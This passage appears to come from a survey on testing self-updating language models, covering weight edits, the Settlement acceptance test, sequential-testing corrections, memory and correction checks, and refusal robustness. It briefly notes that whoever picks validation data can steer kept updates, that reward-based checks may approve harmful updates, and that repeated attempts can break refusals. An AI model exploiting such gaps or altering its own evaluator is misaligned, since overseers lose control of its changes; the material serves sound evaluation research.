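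In the paper, the 6.6-point gain came from session 8, where the model raised one constant by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers. The model's explanation is that this makes the layers' running state decay faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Faisal's account instead attributed the 6.6-point gain to weakening an internal direction. An edit along a measured direction, in session 2, gained 4.0 points.

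The paper also gives the counts behind the net gain. Each model answered the 490 problems eight times, for 3,920 answers. Of these, 439 were right only with session 8's edit and 182 only without it. Those 182 are about 8% of the answers the original model got right, though some would have changed anyway if the original model had been rerun.

To find lasting changes, Fan and colleagues took another 200 problems, picked out those where only one of the two models had succeeded in both of two runs, and reran them with 16 new seeds. All seven of session 8's apparent repairs held up, and it had no apparent regressions to check. Three regressions held up for session 1's edit and two for session 2's, so both edits made the model fail some problems that the original could solve.

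Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so a new edit replaced the previous one. The sessions therefore provide no evidence about edits that accumulate.

### Settlement

Settlement is a test for updates that do accumulate. Luo and colleagues designed it to prevent the damage they had seen when models learned from their own text. It works as follows:

1. Compute an update δ from a chunk of text, but hold it back.
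2. Take a passage q of human-written text that did not produce the update. If no new passage arrives, use one saved from earlier.
3. Measure the loss on q with the current weights W and again with W + δ, keeping the text in the attention window the same.
4. Keep the update if the loss on q does not rise, and judge the next waiting update against the resulting weights.

The baseline was a model that discarded its updates on generated text. At the end of the long book streams, the 125-million-parameter model's loss on human-written text was 0.07 nats above the baseline, and the 760-million-parameter model's was 0.02 nats below it. The intervals for both differences include zero. Keeping every update left gaps of 3.18 and 1.26 nats, respectively.

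Settlement achieved this mostly by rejecting updates. It accepted 22 of 936 updates from generated text in the smaller model and 18 of 312 in the larger. Discarding all of them would have done about as well on these streams, so the stronger evidence for Settlement comes from a stream of only human-written text. There it accepted 89 of 113 updates and reduced the loss by 0.053 nats, slightly more than the 0.045 from keeping all of them.

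Step 4 is essential because updates that pass separately can raise the loss when combined. Luo and colleagues judged 113 updates from human-written text separately against the same starting weights, and all of them passed, but adding them all at once raised the loss by 1.09 nats. To see how this can happen, suppose the loss is w²/2 and the weight w starts at 1. An update of −0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. Ten such updates each pass when judged alone, but together they move w to −4, where the loss is 8.

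The method also needs text that the operator can trust. If reliable labels show which text people wrote, learning only from that text is simpler and did slightly better than Settlement. When at least 39% of the labels were wrong, Settlement did clearly better. However, those errors were accidental, and someone who could choose the validation passages could influence which updates the model keeps.

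Testing an update takes two extra loss measurements in language modelling. It takes much more work for agents, which have to complete whole tasks. In the ALFWorld household tests, the current model and an updated copy each attempted 20 validation tasks before each decision on whether to keep the update. The 12 decisions required 480 extra attempts for a stream of 274 tasks. Agents whose updates were tested this way completed between 88% and 94% of the unfamiliar tasks. Agents without updates averaged 87%, and two of the three agents that kept every update completed none. Across all 274 tasks, the gain over no updates was only one or two percentage points, too small to establish with three runs.

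A test on 20 tasks can detect a collapse in performance but little else. By the formula above, an update that causes no regressions on those 20 tasks could still have a regression rate of 14%.

The choice of score also matters. In the WebShop experiment, Settlement kept an update only if it raised the average reward on ten validation episodes. It accepted ten of 180 blocks of updates, and fully correct purchases rose to 18.5%, from 16.0% without updates. But in the same store, keeping every update had raised the average reward while reducing correct purchases, so a test based on reward could also have approved harmful updates. The validation and final tasks may also have overlapped, because the software did not keep them separate.

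### Many decisions in a row

An operator who tests every update will eventually approve a bad one by luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes to the settings of a numerical program. When the program adopted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, in 76.5% of the runs it accepted at least one change that brought no real improvement.

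Their remedy is to make each test stricter than the one before. If the operator accepts a total risk δ of ever adopting a change that doesn't help, test number k may use a false-approval rate of

α = δ/[k(k + 1)]

These rates add up to at most δ, however many tests follow. If δ is 5%, the allowed rate is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. Under the simplest test Wu and colleagues describe, the tenth test needs about 60% more cases than the first to have the same 80% chance of approving a real improvement. The guarantee also requires fresh cases for each test and an evaluator that the updated system cannot alter.

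Rules that tolerate a small loss carry a different risk, because the losses can add up. If each approved update may lower the score by half a point, 20 updates could lower it by ten. Wu and colleagues trace this problem, called bio-creep, to earlier work on medical prediction models. Comparing each candidate with the original release as well as the current version would reveal the decline.

### Evidence for memory, corrections and preferences

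Some updates are meant to make a model remember what a user said, but a lower loss on the user's words can't show that it does. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song and colleagues propose a framework that matches each claim to behaviour a tester can observe after removing the original text.

| Claim | What the model must do later | Failures to count |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers a fact | Answer direct and reworded questions, including after unrelated tasks | Wrong answers, and changes to unrelated answers |
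| It accepts a correction | Give the new answer and not the old one | Only the old answer, both answers, or neither |
| It has learned a preference | Choose differently where other choices are plausible | Ignoring the preference, or applying it where it doesn't belong |
| It keeps users apart | Answer a second user without using the first user's information | Leakage between users |
| It can forget on request | Stop using the deleted information | Continued use, or damage to other answers |

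One of the team's experiments shows why these tests have to be run together. After one gradient step, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could not state any of 48 invented facts. After 16 steps, it answered 35 of 48 direct questions and 26 of 48 reworded ones, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 141 out of 144 to 14. Stopping at four steps did not help, since the model still recalled none of the facts and had already lost six more unrelated answers.

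When an update corrects an old answer, a scorer that checks only for the new answer will also accept replies that repeat the old one. Song and colleagues therefore count a reply as correct only if it contains the new answer without the old one. This rule can be too strict. One system correctly replied "revok-247, not lixume-235", but the rule counts this as a failure because both codes appear.

The framework also requires a comparison with a memory outside the weights, such as a searchable file of notes. In the easy version of the test, a keyword search found the right note for all 48 facts. When the researchers reworded the notes and added decoys, the top result was wrong every time. When the file contained both an old note and its correction, the search ranked the old note first in all 24 cases. External memory therefore needs the same check for stale answers, although deleting a note is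 much simpler than removing a fact from the weights. The experiments did not test deletion or leakage between users.

### Rare requests, refusals and later updates

Even a large random sample may contain none of the requests that matter most. If one request in 100,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a random sample of 30,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. Testers can write such cases themselves and report the results separately, but this covers only the cases they think of.

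Refusals need their own test set for the same reason. The 27-billion-parameter model's reserved problems were all mathematics, and Settlement measured how well a model predicted old books. An update could pass either test and still weaken refusals, as training on everyday instructions often does. If a model still refuses 3,000 out of 3,000 harmful requests after an update, the upper bound on the rate of broken refusals is 0.1%. But people looking for harmful answers choose their wording and try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

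Approval also applies only to the weights that the tester examined. The next update starts from those weights and may interact with the approved change, so the tester has to repeat the earlier tests, including those for refusals, on the combined result. The requests a model receives may also change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that deploying an edit changes the conditions in which it is judged. For example, a coding assistant that becomes better at large changes may start to receive larger jobs than any in its test set. The paper's method requires stronger evidence the more an edit shifts the data, and rejects the edit if the evidence is inconclusive.
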